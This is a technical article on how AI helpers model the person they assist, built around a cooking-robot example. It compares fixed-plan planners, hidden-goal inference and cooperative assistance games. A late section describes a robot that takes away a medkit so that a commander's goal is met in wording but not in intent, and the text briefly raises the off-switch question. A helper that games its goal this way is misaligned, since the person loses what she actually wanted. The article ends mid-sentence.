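# Assistance games compared with assistance that takes a person's plan as given

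## What a helper has to assume about the person it helps

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing exactly what she wants. The machine and the person share one measure of success, hers, which only she knows at the start. The model addresses an older problem of how a robot or a piece of software should act when the value of its actions depends on someone else's aims. In simpler approaches, the machine takes the person's plan as given and works around it, or takes her habits as given and infers her aim from them. The choice of approach determines much of how the machine behaves, including what it does when she changes her mind or tells it to stop.

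Suppose a woman is cooking while a robot watches. She is the principal, the person who gets the help, and the robot is the helper. She has put a bowl on the counter, opened a cupboard and reached for the flour. The robot can open doors, fetch things or stay out of the way. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar test in a computer game, where a program watched people cook one of eight recipes, with six ingredients on two shelves, and tried to save them steps.

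A robot helping someone cook could take her next steps as given. It assumes she is following the pancake recipe on the fridge, in which eggs come after flour, so it fetches the eggs without considering whether she wants pancakes.

The helper could instead hold her habits fixed. It does not know which dish she wants, but it has a rule for how people behave when they want pancakes and when they want an omelette, so it can treat the flour as evidence that she wants pancakes.

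The robot could instead assume little more than that they both want her to get the dish she wants. It still needs a list of possible dishes and a rough probability for each. But she knows the robot is watching, so she may take the flour out early or hold up the packet to signal what she wants. Her behaviour now depends on what she expects the robot to infer from it.

### The basic terms

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where each ingredient sits, which door is open and what is in the bowl. An *action* is one move by either party, including doing nothing. A *reward function* gives every outcome a number for how good it is for her. In the cooking game of Fern and colleagues, every action except pouring has a reward of −1, so the best way to make a dish is roughly the one with the fewest steps. The *reward parameter*, written θ, is the unknown quantity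 that determines which reward function is hers. In the cooking game, θ is the dish she wants, but it can be more complex. For an assistant that writes code, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest using a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

A *plan* is a particular sequence of actions: fetch flour, fetch eggs, fetch milk, mix, heat. A *policy* is a rule that covers every situation, possibly with some chance in it. If the flour is in the cupboard, she fetches it nine times out of ten; if it is already on the counter, she goes for the eggs. The difference starts to matter once a helper gets involved. Suppose the robot puts the eggs out before she gets to them. Her policy has an entry for that, while her plan, read literally, still has her walking to the fridge. (Recipes in the cooking game were looser than this: the ingredients could come in any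 order, as long as mixing came before heating.)

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the current state came about. For example, the pan heats up when she turns the knob, whatever she did five minutes ago. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision-maker cannot see part of the state and has to rely on indirect evidence about it. The robot faces a POMDP because it can see the shelves and the bowl but not the dish she has in mind.

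Its *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. Perhaps she makes omelettes most evenings, so before she moves the robot gives omelette 80 percent and pancakes 20. When she takes an action *a*, Bayes' rule revises the belief:

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The rule multiplies the old probability of each dish by the chance that she would take that action if she wanted that dish, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. It does not supply $P(a \mid \theta)$, the link between what she wants and what she does, so somebody has to assume it or learn it from data.

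### From behaviour back to a goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards. The classic version assumes that the behaviour is optimal for the reward, but even this strong assumption does not identify a single reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) points out that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal, just as putting flour in a bowl is consistent with making either pancakes or bread. The paper therefore uses heuristics that prefer the reward function under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives.

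Inferring a person's reward does not settle what the robot's own objective should be. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can learn, by watching people in the morning, that they want coffee. The robot's objective should be for those people to get coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

People also slip, dither and take the long way round. The usual repair is to model her as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she chooses better actions more often but not always:

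$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta)\big)}$$

$Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well from then on. The rationality parameter β is zero or greater. At β = 0, she picks at random. As β grows without limit, she takes only the best action. If several actions tie for best, she is equally likely to take any of them (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*).

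To put numbers on the kitchen, say she wants pancakes and can reach for either flour or cheese. If she takes the flour, the dish costs her six steps in all. If she takes the cheese it costs eight, because she has to fetch it and then put it back. At −1 a step the two values are −6 and −8, and with β = 1 the probability that she reaches for the flour is

$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-8}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

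If she wanted an omelette, the two values would be swapped and the probability of her reaching for the flour would be 0.12. If the robot starts with a 20 percent belief in pancakes, Bayes' rule raises that to 65 percent after one reach for the flour. With β = 0.5, which means the robot expects her to make more mistakes, the same reach raises it only to 40 percent, and the robot would still consider the omelette more likely.

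β is not the only assumption in the formula. The sum in the denominator runs over everything she could have done, and the robot has to guess that list too. Let it add sugar, which is as good a start on pancakes as flour is and as useless for an omelette. With β back at 1, its confidence in pancakes after the flour drops from 65 percent to 52, because a pancake-maker now has two good first moves and flour is only one of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat this list of options as an ingredient in its own right, and a risky one when nobody has written it down. They show how far the recipe stretches. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the choice is evidence about what she wants, and even a pair of shoes lined up at the door is evidence that somebody cared to line them up.

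*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces this formula to work by Luce in 1959 and Ziebart in 2010. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for a person who settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The wider the margin, the lower the β. The formula remains the default, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. But it models little besides noise in people's choices. For example, a cook who is still learning a recipe makes errors that shrink with practice, which a single fixed β cannot represent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately will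 take richer models that represent the reasons people act on.

### Three models of the principal

To state the three ways of treating the cook more exactly, let $\pi_H$ be her policy, $\pi_R$ the helper's policy, and $J(\pi_H, \pi_R)$ the total reward the two can expect when they follow those policies. The helper's *best response* is the $\pi_R$ that maximizes $J$ when $\pi_H$ is held fixed.

| | What the helper takes as known | What it infers | Does she react to the helper? | What it maximises |
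|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-plan model** | Her sequence of actions | Nothing about her goal; at most, beforehand, which plan she is on | No; her steps go ahead as listed | The reward or speed of its own actions, given her steps |
| **Fixed-policy model** | The rule that links her goal to her actions, and the possible goals | Her goal, θ | To changes in the kitchen, yes; to what the helper believes, no | $J$ over its own policy, with $\pi_H$ held fixed |
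| **Assistance game** | That they share one reward function, and the starting odds over θ | θ, from actions she may have chosen in order to inform it | Yes, and she may act partly to teach it | $J$ over both policies together |

The fourth column needs the most care. In the fixed-policy model, the person still responds to changes the robot makes. If it puts the eggs on the counter, she uses them. But she never picks an action for its effect on the robot's belief. Fern and colleagues state that their model treats the person as oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs. They also let her follow any policy, good or bad, so a fixed policy need not be rational.

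Some published work draws these lines differently. Laidlaw and colleagues count Fern's hidden-goal model as one of the two original assistance games, and they train their own assistant as a best response to a fixed model of a human player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish Fern's model from their own because it treats the person as part of the environment and so leaves out her incentive to teach. Their boundary is better, because a helper that expects the person to teach it can draw different conclusions from the same evidence than one that doesn't.

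"Fixed-plan model" is a descriptive label that no school of researchers uses for itself. The work it describes was published as human-aware planning, plan recognition and proactive assistance, and *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) cites papers under all three headings. These headings don't reliably indicate what a system assumes. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021) classes its method as human-aware planning, yet its robot keeps a belief about the person's current subtask, such as picking up an onion, and revises it as she moves. *NOPA* (2023), a home assistant, infers the person's goal from her past actions and keeps replanning. *Smart Help* (2024), which has "proactive" in its subtitle, penalises the helper during training for finishing a job that the person could have handled alone. This penalty builds in an assumption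 about what she wants from help that none of the three models contains by itself.

Many systems mix the models. A common approach is to infer the person's goal or plan and then treat it as certain, ignoring any remaining uncertainty. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of using a belief about the person's goal in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. One draws a single goal at random from the belief and follows the best policy for it. The other picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the goals that are still possible. The single-goal method can take the quickest route to the most likely goal even when that puts another likely goal out of reach, whereas averaging keeps both goals reachable. But averaging failed in one problem where the inference was inaccurate, and picking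 a goal at random sometimes helped there by luck.

### Where the models came from

Plan recognition, the task of working out someone's plan from the steps so far, is the oldest strand. It had no notion of cost or reward, as Fern and colleagues note, so it could identify a plan without determining what a helper should do about it. Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and his 2000 paper with Ng gave the first algorithms. In 2007 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published the conference version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, which made the person's goal the hidden part of a POMDP and had the assistant choose actions to lower the overall cost. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell made the person a second player and called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement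 learning (CIRL). Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) built a general proposal around this idea. It argues that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that the machine should start out uncertain what those are, and that its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly. Its efficient learning methods approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the best joint policy's reward, and it proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

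### Where the models part

The three robots often behave alike. If she is making pancakes from the recipe on the fridge, all three fetch the eggs. They differ when she does something odd, such as reaching for the salt where the recipe has sugar. The robot that follows her plan may carry on with the recipe, since the plan doesn't cover this, or it may treat the salt as her new plan and hand it to her. The robot that reasons from her habits has to judge whether she has made a mistake or is making a different dish, and with a high β it will lean towards the different dish. In an assistance game, the robot can also ask her, if the answer is worth the interruption. The first dispute is over how far a helper should defer to her in ordinary work like this, and when it should question or overrule her.

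The person may also want the robot to stop. A robot that takes her instructions as settled stops because she told it to. A robot that maximises her reward under uncertainty treats her attempt to switch it off as evidence that carrying on would be bad for her. The off-switch game is about whether that evidence is always enough to make it stop.

A helper that takes a person's plan as given goes wrong when she changes her mind, or when the plan never served her goal. A helper that assumes she follows a fixed policy can go wrong even when she does everything right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example with building blocks and two possible target shapes. For the shape she wants, the next block has to go at the side; for the other, it can go at the side or on top. The robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone, so it learns little when she puts a block at the side, since that move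 suits both shapes. If it began more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move available to her will stop it from building the wrong thing, however rational it assumes she is. A robot that expects her to choose moves that signal her goal can interpret the same move as a message and switch to the right shape, but it may also infer a message when she intended none.

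## Taking her plan as given

A helper that takes the cook's plan as given needs to know what she will do next and when, so that it can fit its own actions around hers. It doesn't have to work out whether she reached for the flour to tell it something.

Much of the case for such helpers rests on the idea that the person's plan should come first. In *Planning with Resource Conflicts in Human-Robot Cohabitation*, Chakraborti, Zhang and colleagues (2016) say that people who share a workspace with robots "would expect a higher priority on their plans" and would reject a robot that got in their way without explanation. On this view, the robot should preserve her plan even if it must give up the best plan for its own work.

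A plan is also easier to obtain than a value. A supervisor can give the robot an assembly sequence, and the robot can check each predicted step against what she does next. It can't check a reward function this way, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. According to *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), robots help especially well with structured tasks when they know in advance the sequence of steps, the measure of progress and the opportunities to help. But Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, think that exact knowledge of both a person's goal and her way of pursuing it exists only in rigid settings, such as a factory line with a fixed order of work.

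Working around her plan is also more predictable, because she still has a plan that works if the robot breaks down. It also protects preferences that nobody has written down. The cook may fetch the eggs herself because she likes to check them, and a robot that keeps its changes to her plan short is less likely to interfere with that. *Planning for Serendipity* (Chakraborti, Briggs and colleagues, 2015) builds this into its planner, which sometimes leaves her work that the robot could have done.

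### Planning for serendipity

Their setting is a search-and-rescue operation in a building of rooms and hallways. A commander needs a medkit to treat casualties in room 1. A robot is in the same building, but nobody has told it to help and she doesn't expect it to. The serendipity in the title is the stroke of luck she has if the robot happens to meet her in a hallway with a medkit, which makes the rest of her plan easier.

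The robot starts from a description of the building, a list of the actions each of them can take, her goal, and the plan she is following. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects on the world. The robot works out her plan by assuming that she follows the one with the lowest total cost that reaches her goal. In the basic version, the robot knows all of this for certain, and the two cannot talk.

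It then looks for a *composite plan* $\pi_A$, a timetable that gives each of them at most one action per step. Her share of the timetable is $\pi_A(H)$, and her original plan is $\pi_H$. The robot may cut a stretch out of her plan, from step $i$ to step $j$, if her share then has this form:

$$\pi_A(H) = \big(\text{steps from } \pi_H[1:i-1]\big)\cdot \text{detour}\cdot \big(\text{steps from } \pi_H[j+1:\text{end}]\big), \qquad C(\pi_A(H)) < C(\pi_H)$$

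$C$ is cost, and the dots join the pieces end to end. Outside the detour, she does only things that were already in her plan. This rules out some tricks. Suppose she plans to collect a medkit from room 7, and the robot could save her time by meeting her in hallway 4 with another. The robot could lock room 7 so that she has to walk on without one. But she might go looking for the key, which was never part of her plan, and the robot's help would be wasted.

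Two more constraints follow from the fact that she doesn't expect help. Since she doesn't know it is coming, she will carry out every step before the handover exactly as planned. If her route takes her to a medkit in room 5 first, she will pick that one up, and a robot that meets her later with another has wasted its time. The composite plan must therefore leave her steps before the detour unchanged. And since the robot has promised her nothing, she can't rely on it afterwards. When the detour ends, at step $i'$, everything that would have been true after step $j$ of her own plan has to be true:

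$$\delta'\big(\mathcal{I}, \pi_A[1:i']\big) \models \delta\big(\mathcal{I}_H, \pi_H[1:j]\big)$$

Here $\delta$ and $\delta'$ give the state that results from taking a sequence of actions from a starting state $\mathcal{I}$, and $\models$ means that the state on the left contains every fact in the state on the right. From then on the robot does nothing and she finishes alone.

The planner solves all this as an *integer program*, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values. The variable $x_{a,t}$ is 1 if someone takes action $a$ at step $t$ and 0 if nobody does. Two more variables, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, mark where the interruption begins and ends. The program minimises

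$$\sum_{a}\sum_{t} C_a\, x_{a,t} + K\,\lvert \xi_2-\xi_1\rvert$$

where $C_a$ is the cost of action $a$ and $K$ is a large constant that penalises long interruptions. The constraints make the facts at each step follow from the actions before it, hold her early steps in place and stop the robot after $\xi_2$. An optional constraint keeps the total cost, the robot's actions included, no higher than the cost of her original plan.

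In the worked example, without help, she walks down a line of hallways, turns into room 2 for a medkit, comes back and reaches room 1, which takes thirteen actions. With help, she finishes in eleven, because the robot fetches another kit from room 3 and hands it to her in hallway 4 at step six. The robot takes four actions, not counting the handover. If its actions count as much as hers, the pair uses fifteen actions instead of thirteen. The help is worthwhile only if a robot action counts for less than half of one of hers.

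That arithmetic largely explains the results. Chakraborti and colleagues generated 200 random problems in the same building and lowered the cost of the robot's actions in stages. Plans without help had an average cost of 9.825.

| Discount on the robot's actions | Problems where it could help unannounced | Average cost | Problems where it could help if it could talk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
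| 0% | 1% | 9.82 | 13% | 9.72 |
| 50% | 12% | 9.76 | 40% | 9.25 |
| 90% | 32% | 9.55 | 70% | 8.51 |

Even when the robot's actions cost a tenth as much as hers, unannounced help lowered the average cost by less than 3 percent. When the robot could announce its help, the reduction was about 13 percent, which is an upper limit because the simulation assigned no cost to talking. Talking helps because it lets her change the early steps of her plan. If her medkit is in room 7, near the start of her route, she will have collected it before the robot can reach her, so the robot can't help without an announcement. If the robot can tell her it will be in hallway 4 with a kit, she can skip room 7.

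The commander in these runs was also a planner. Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small Nao robot and a human colleague in a miniature of the building, but they did not examine which interruptions people respond to, leaving that for later studies.

### When the robot has work of its own

The paper on resource conflicts gives the robot a patient to treat as well. There are two medkits in the building, and the robot no longer knows for certain where the commander is going, so it has to recognise her goal from what she does. It uses a method that Ramírez and Geffner published in 2010, which puts an ordinary planner to work on the question. For each goal $G$ that she might have, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the actions $O$ seen so far and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference in cost gives the likelihood:

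$$P(O\mid G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = C(G \text{ without } O) - C(G \text{ with } O)$$

When the cook reaches for the flour, $\Delta$ is 2 for pancakes and −2 for the omelette, and the likelihoods are the same as for the Boltzmann-rational cook. So even a helper that infers only her plan has to assume that she pursues her goals fairly efficiently.

The robot derives a set of likely plans from her likely goals. It uses those plans to compute a *resource profile*, the probability at each step that she will be using a particular medkit. It then chooses its own plan with an integer program that trades off the plan's cost against the overlap between its use of the medkits and hers.

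Suppose she will be using medkit 1 from step 7 to step 12, and the robot has to treat someone in hallway 3. If the robot plans twelve steps ahead, it goes to room 3 for the other kit, even though this makes its own plan less efficient, which Chakraborti and colleagues call compromise. If it plans further ahead, it finds that she is bringing medkit 1 to the room it is already in. It waits thirteen steps, picks up the kit when she has finished, and does its job with six actions instead of twelve. If every alternative clashes with her plan or is too inefficient, the robot can negotiate by asking, "Can you please not use medkit1 from time 7 to 9?" If she refuses, it can go back to the compromise.

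They tested the planner on 360 simulated problems. When the robot looked ten steps ahead, it ran into an actual conflict in 53.3 percent of runs, the same rate as when it followed its own best plan. The rate fell to 11.9 percent when it looked thirteen steps ahead and 6.6 percent at sixteen. The robot could respect her plan because it had time to wait. A robot with an urgent patient of its own would be less able to defer to her.

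Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025) study a related problem in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*. A robot must carry on its own task indefinitely among people whose tasks it doesn't know, adapting to them as much as possible and guiding them as little as possible.

### Recognising her plan in time to help

Recognition gets more reliable as she does more, but by then there is less left to help with. Once the cook has put the flour, eggs and milk on the counter, the robot can be sure she is making pancakes, but it has nothing left to fetch. In *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners*, Freedman and Zilberstein (2017) therefore run recognition and planning together, so that each uses the other's unfinished results. They call this *responsive planning*.

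Freedman, Fung and colleagues (2019), in *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction*, turned it into a working loop. The robot watches her first actions and computes a probability for each goal, as described above. It then looks for *necessities*, conditions the likely goals have in common. Each condition's weight is the total probability of the goals that need it. The conditions with weights above a threshold τ become the robot's temporary goal. After one reach for the flour, the kitchen robot gave pancakes 65 percent and the omelette 35. Both need eggs, so eggs have a weight of 100 percent, flour 65 and cheese 35. With τ at 80 percent, the robot fetches only the eggs, which she will need for either dish.

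Next, the robot plans a joint route to the temporary goal, with actions for itself and for her, and carries out its first move. If her action matches the joint plan, the robot continues. If not, it treats her action as new evidence and goes back to recognition. The robot takes her plan as given for one move at a time, and only for the part that her possible goals share.

Freedman and colleagues showed the system at a planning conference in July 2019, where about fifteen people watched it or played with it over an hour. The player chose a word and took turns with the program to stack lettered blocks until they spelled it. The threshold τ was hard to set. "Mother" and "father" end in the same four letters, and with τ too low the program tried to put both the O and the A on top of the T, which is impossible, so it found no plan and did nothing. With τ at 0.9 and the two words at a combined probability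 of 80 percent, it found no necessities and again did nothing. In a few games it froze while holding a block that the player needed. Some players treated the game as a puzzle and began signalling to the program with moves it could easily interpret, so they no longer behaved like people with a fixed plan.

In *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (2026), the robot waits until the person has finished changing something in the workspace, infers the arrangement she seems to be aiming for, and then decides whether to act or keep waiting. A finished change is a less ambiguous sign of her goal than a reach in progress, but because the robot waits for it, it can't help with that change.

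### How much the help is worth

Freedman, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose a simple measure. A person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie alone. With a robot that preheats the oven and fetches things while she works, the pair needs six. The robot's *helpfulness* is the difference, three steps, and its *relative helpfulness* is

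$$H_R = \frac{\text{cost}(\text{human alone}) - \text{cost}(\text{human-robot team})}{\text{cost}(\text{human alone})} = \frac{9-6}{9} \approx 33.3\%.$$

A robot that stands idle scores zero, and one that keeps dropping the flour scores below zero. A robot that cuts the oven's power cord, making the pie impossible, has a helpfulness of minus infinity. A third version, *normalised helpfulness*, divides the saving by the largest saving any joint plan could have achieved, which makes the score fairer for a robot asked to help with a small job.

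In simulated kitchens with six dishes, the best joint plans cut the number of steps by a third to a half. A robot that only watched for its first two steps still got the pie finished in six steps, as fast as any joint plan could. But in 2,100 simulated breakfasts with a different program, the robot helped less on average the more risk-averse its designers made it, because it held back until it was sure what she was making.

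The answer depends heavily on whose costs go into the formula. In the commander's medkit example, the handover cut her plan from thirteen elapsed steps to eleven, a relative helpfulness of plus 15 percent. When both parties' actions count equally, the same handover raised the total from thirteen actions to fifteen, or minus 15 percent. Freedman and colleagues point out that if the formula counts only her effort, a robot that can do the whole job alone scores highest by doing all of it, which makes it "a lackey" and encourages her to be lazy.

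The formula also requires knowing what she would have done without the robot. Taking that from a recording can be misleading, as Patel and Chernova show. They first tested two earlier systems that learn a household's routine, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, against a fixed record of the residents' actions. The systems scored 0.634 and 0.677 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both wrong moves and missed chances. When a language model played the resident and could accept, undo or redirect whatever the robot did, the scores dropped to 0.216 and 0.002. STREAK created so much work that the resident had to take about 160 extra actions for every 100 she would have taken alone.

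Patel and Chernova's own system, which infers goals as well as actions and stops repeating moves that the simulated resident rejects, saved 17.7 percent of her actions. A robot that knew in advance where she would move each object saved 44.4 percent, so knowing the plan helps a great deal when it is available. The resident was still fairly compliant, with almost no freedom to take up new goals once the robot had saved her time.

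### Help she has to notice

In *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) consider help that benefits a person only if she changes her plan. Their commander also needs a medkit but doesn't know where to find one, so she would have to search every room. The robot knows her goal, what she can and can't see, and how she plans. It collects a medkit in a wagon while running its own errand, shows her the medkit, and leaves the wagon in room E. She can then go straight there. If the robot had left the wagon without showing her what was inside, she would have kept searching.

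This is a borderline case of the fixed-plan model. The robot tries to replace her plan with a lower-cost one, while holding fixed the way she makes plans. It searches over sequences of its own actions and simulates what she would believe and which plan she would choose after each one. The robot's plan must lower her cost, and she must be able to see that it does. Among the plans that meet both conditions, the robot minimises a weighted sum of her cost and the time she spends watching it. In one simulated problem, her cost fell from 15 to 3 when the robot took more time and to 5 when it took less.

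Two online studies tested whether people recognise such help. Participants saw illustrations of the robot at work, with and without the one action that informs her. In the first study, 6 of 31 people thought the robot was assisting them when it didn't show the wagon, compared with 25 of 31 when it did. In the second, the informative action was an announcement that four rooms were empty, and 6 of 27 people thought the robot was assisting them without it, compared with 24 of 27 with it.

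In the second scenario, the commander's task is to find all the medkits on the floor. The robot collects two, leaves one in room E for her, and takes the other away. Kulkarni and colleagues count this as hiding needless complexity, and it succeeds by their measure because she now has only one medkit to find. But a commander who wanted every medkit on the floor might have had a use for the second. The robot has satisfied the wording of her goal by changing how many medkits are on the floor, and the measure doesn't penalize this.

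*ProVox* (2025) keeps the person in charge by having the robot ask her before it acts. The robot, which plans with a language model, helps someone pack a child's lunchbox. After each instruction, it suggests what to do next, shows and speaks its plan, and waits for her to confirm. In a user study, this reduced the robot's idle time. Her answer is also better evidence of her plan than any amount of watching.

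### When the plan won't work

None of this helps if the plan is bad. If the commander's planned route goes through a corridor that collapsed ten minutes ago, a robot that preserves her plan will only help her reach the corridor faster. *BASIS* (2026) gives a software example in which a user sees an error message about a missing module, concludes that the package isn't installed, and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The actual problem is that the wrong software environment is active, so the assistant can follow her instruction exactly and leave her with the same error. A plan can also become outdated because she has changed her mind, and nothing in the objective of a robot built only to see the plan completed would lead it to stop.

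Caglar and Sreedharan (2024), in *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetrys*, have a reply for cases where her plan is flawed because of what she believes. In their example, a woman walks through a kitchen to switch on one of two ovens. She doesn't know that someone has spilled oil in front of the right-hand one. The door to that side of the kitchen opens only one way, so once she goes through she can't get back to the left-hand oven. The assistant has detected the oil through sensors, and it can speak to her but can't touch anything.

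The assistant keeps two models of the task, hers and its own, and checks every possible step in both. If a step works in her model but fails in its own, the assistant marks the plan as failing. It can then treat "she reaches her goal by a plan that fails" and "she reaches her goal by a plan that works" as two rival goals, and use ordinary goal recognition to work out which she is heading for. The assistant can therefore compute a probability of failure, $P_F$, without listing every plan she might follow.

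If the assistant decides to speak, it looks for the smallest correction to her beliefs that ensures she won't choose a plan that fails. It tells her about the oil and doesn't mention the weather. She then makes a new plan herself.

The timing is harder. In the kitchen the assistant becomes confident of failure only once she is through the door. A warning then saves her from a fall but leaves her stuck on the wrong side with no oven she can safely reach. Caglar and Sreedharan therefore compare the cost of a warning, $c_E$, with an estimate of the cost of staying silent for one more step:

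$$\hat{C}_{\text{silent}} = P_F \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, C(s')$$

$C(s')$ is $c_f$, the cost of a failure, if her next step leaves her unable to reach her goal, and $c_E$, the cost of a warning, if it doesn't. The assistant speaks as soon as the estimate exceeds $c_E$. If $c_f$ is ten times $c_E$ and there is an even chance that her next step is irreversible, the assistant speaks at a failure probability of only 0.2, because the estimate is then 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.1 times $c_E$.

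They tested this on four standard planning problems with simulated users whose models lacked some of the rules. An assistant that waited until failure looked likely spoke too late in 72% to 96% of cases. The early-warning version never spoke too late and usually spoke within the first three steps, but it took minutes to compute, and half an hour on one problem. The scores count missed failures but not needless warnings, which matter because a user who hears too many may stop listening.

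In the tests, the penalty for a failure was only twice the penalty for a warning. Under the formula, an assistant with those penalties can't give a warning until failure is more likely than not, so something else in the implementation must explain how early the warnings came.

The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) waits longer to intervene, staying silent about a false belief until it blocks the person's task. When a man can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him. Waiting is fine in this case, but help would come too late if a false belief had already led him through a one-way door.

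The reply to the objection requires the assistant to know her goal, because in Caglar and Sreedharan's model a failure is any state from which she can't reach it. If the assistant knew only her plan, it could report that oil blocks the sixth step, but it couldn't tell whether the other oven would do just as well or whether the door mattered. The model doesn't even assume that the assistant knows her plan. The only part of the original view that remains is that she, not the assistant, chooses the plan.

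The serendipity planner already needed her goal, both to predict her plan and to check that the composite plan achieved it. But a goal in these planners is a condition that the world either meets or doesn't, such as an oven being on. A cook may prefer the right-hand oven for bread, accept the left one if she is in a hurry, and give up on baking if it means mopping the floor. To help her choose, the robot needs to know how much she values each outcome, which she probably hasn't written down.

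## Treating her behaviour as fixed and inferring her goal

A helper may be able to watch the cook and work out what she hasn't written down, if it knows how her behaviour depends on what she wants. The hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues represents that dependence as a fixed rule and treats everything else as a planning problem.

### The hidden-goal model

A *hidden-goal Markov decision process* is a tuple with nine parts, $\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G\rangle$.

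| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The states, which both can see | Where each ingredient is, which door is open |
| $G$ | A finite set of possible goals | The dishes she might cook |
| $A$ | Her actions | Fetch, pour, mix, heat |
| $A'$ | The helper's actions, usually including doing nothing | Fetch, open a door, wait |
| $T$ | The probability of each next state, given the state, the goal and the action | Opening one door shuts the other |
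| $R$ | The reward for each action, given the state and the goal | −1 for almost every action |
| $\pi$ | Her policy: the probability of each action, given the state and her goal | How she goes about making an omelette |
| $I_S$, $I_G$ | The starting odds over states and over goals | What is on the shelves, what she usually cooks |

Each episode begins with a randomly drawn state and goal. The helper sees the state and her actions but never the goal, which stays the same throughout the episode. They take turns, one action each, until one of them achieves the goal or time runs out. The helper tries to maximize the expected total reward, counted from her point of view.

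The key assumption is that her policy $\pi$ is fixed, so it has the same role in the mathematics as the physics of the kitchen. The helper acts, then she responds according to $\pi$, much as the pan heats up when someone turns the knob. If the helper knew her goal, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process in which each step combined its action with her response. Because it doesn't know her goal, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This formulation allows $\pi$ to be any policy, good or bad.

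That freedom is the best argument for the model. A helper that takes her plan as given can only make her chosen route easier, whereas a helper in the hidden-goal model treats the route only as evidence of what she wants. Suppose she walks to the flour the long way round, by the window, because she likes the view. The helper can infer that she wants flour and fetch it by the short way. Fern and colleagues compare this to a secretary who learns the boss's habits to help her, without trying to imitate her.

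She also doesn't have to do anything special, or even know that the helper is there. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) makes a similar point about robots that learn from demonstrations. People may find it easier to do a task nearly as well as they can than to teach it optimally, because a good teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. The assumption also simplifies the computation. As Laidlaw and colleagues note, finding the best helper is a single-agent problem when her policy is fixed.

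### One update and one choice

Suppose she might be making bread, soup or tea, and she takes the route by the window. The helper has learned from past meals that she goes that way 80 percent of the time when she is making bread and 20 percent of the time otherwise.

| Dish | Belief before | Chance she goes by the window | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
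| Soup | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| Tea | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |

A helper that expected her to take the shortest route would have counted the same walk as evidence against bread.

To choose its own action, the helper of Fern and colleagues scores each option by its average value over the goals:

$$H(s,a) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid \text{observations})\; Q_g(s,a)$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from action $a$ if her goal is $g$. One version estimates it by assuming that the helper takes this single action and she finishes alone. Suppose the helper can weigh out flour, boil water or do nothing. Weighing out flour saves her four steps if she is making bread. If she isn't, it costs her four, because she has to put the flour away and wipe the counter. Boiling water saves three steps for soup or tea and makes no difference to bread. The expected savings are

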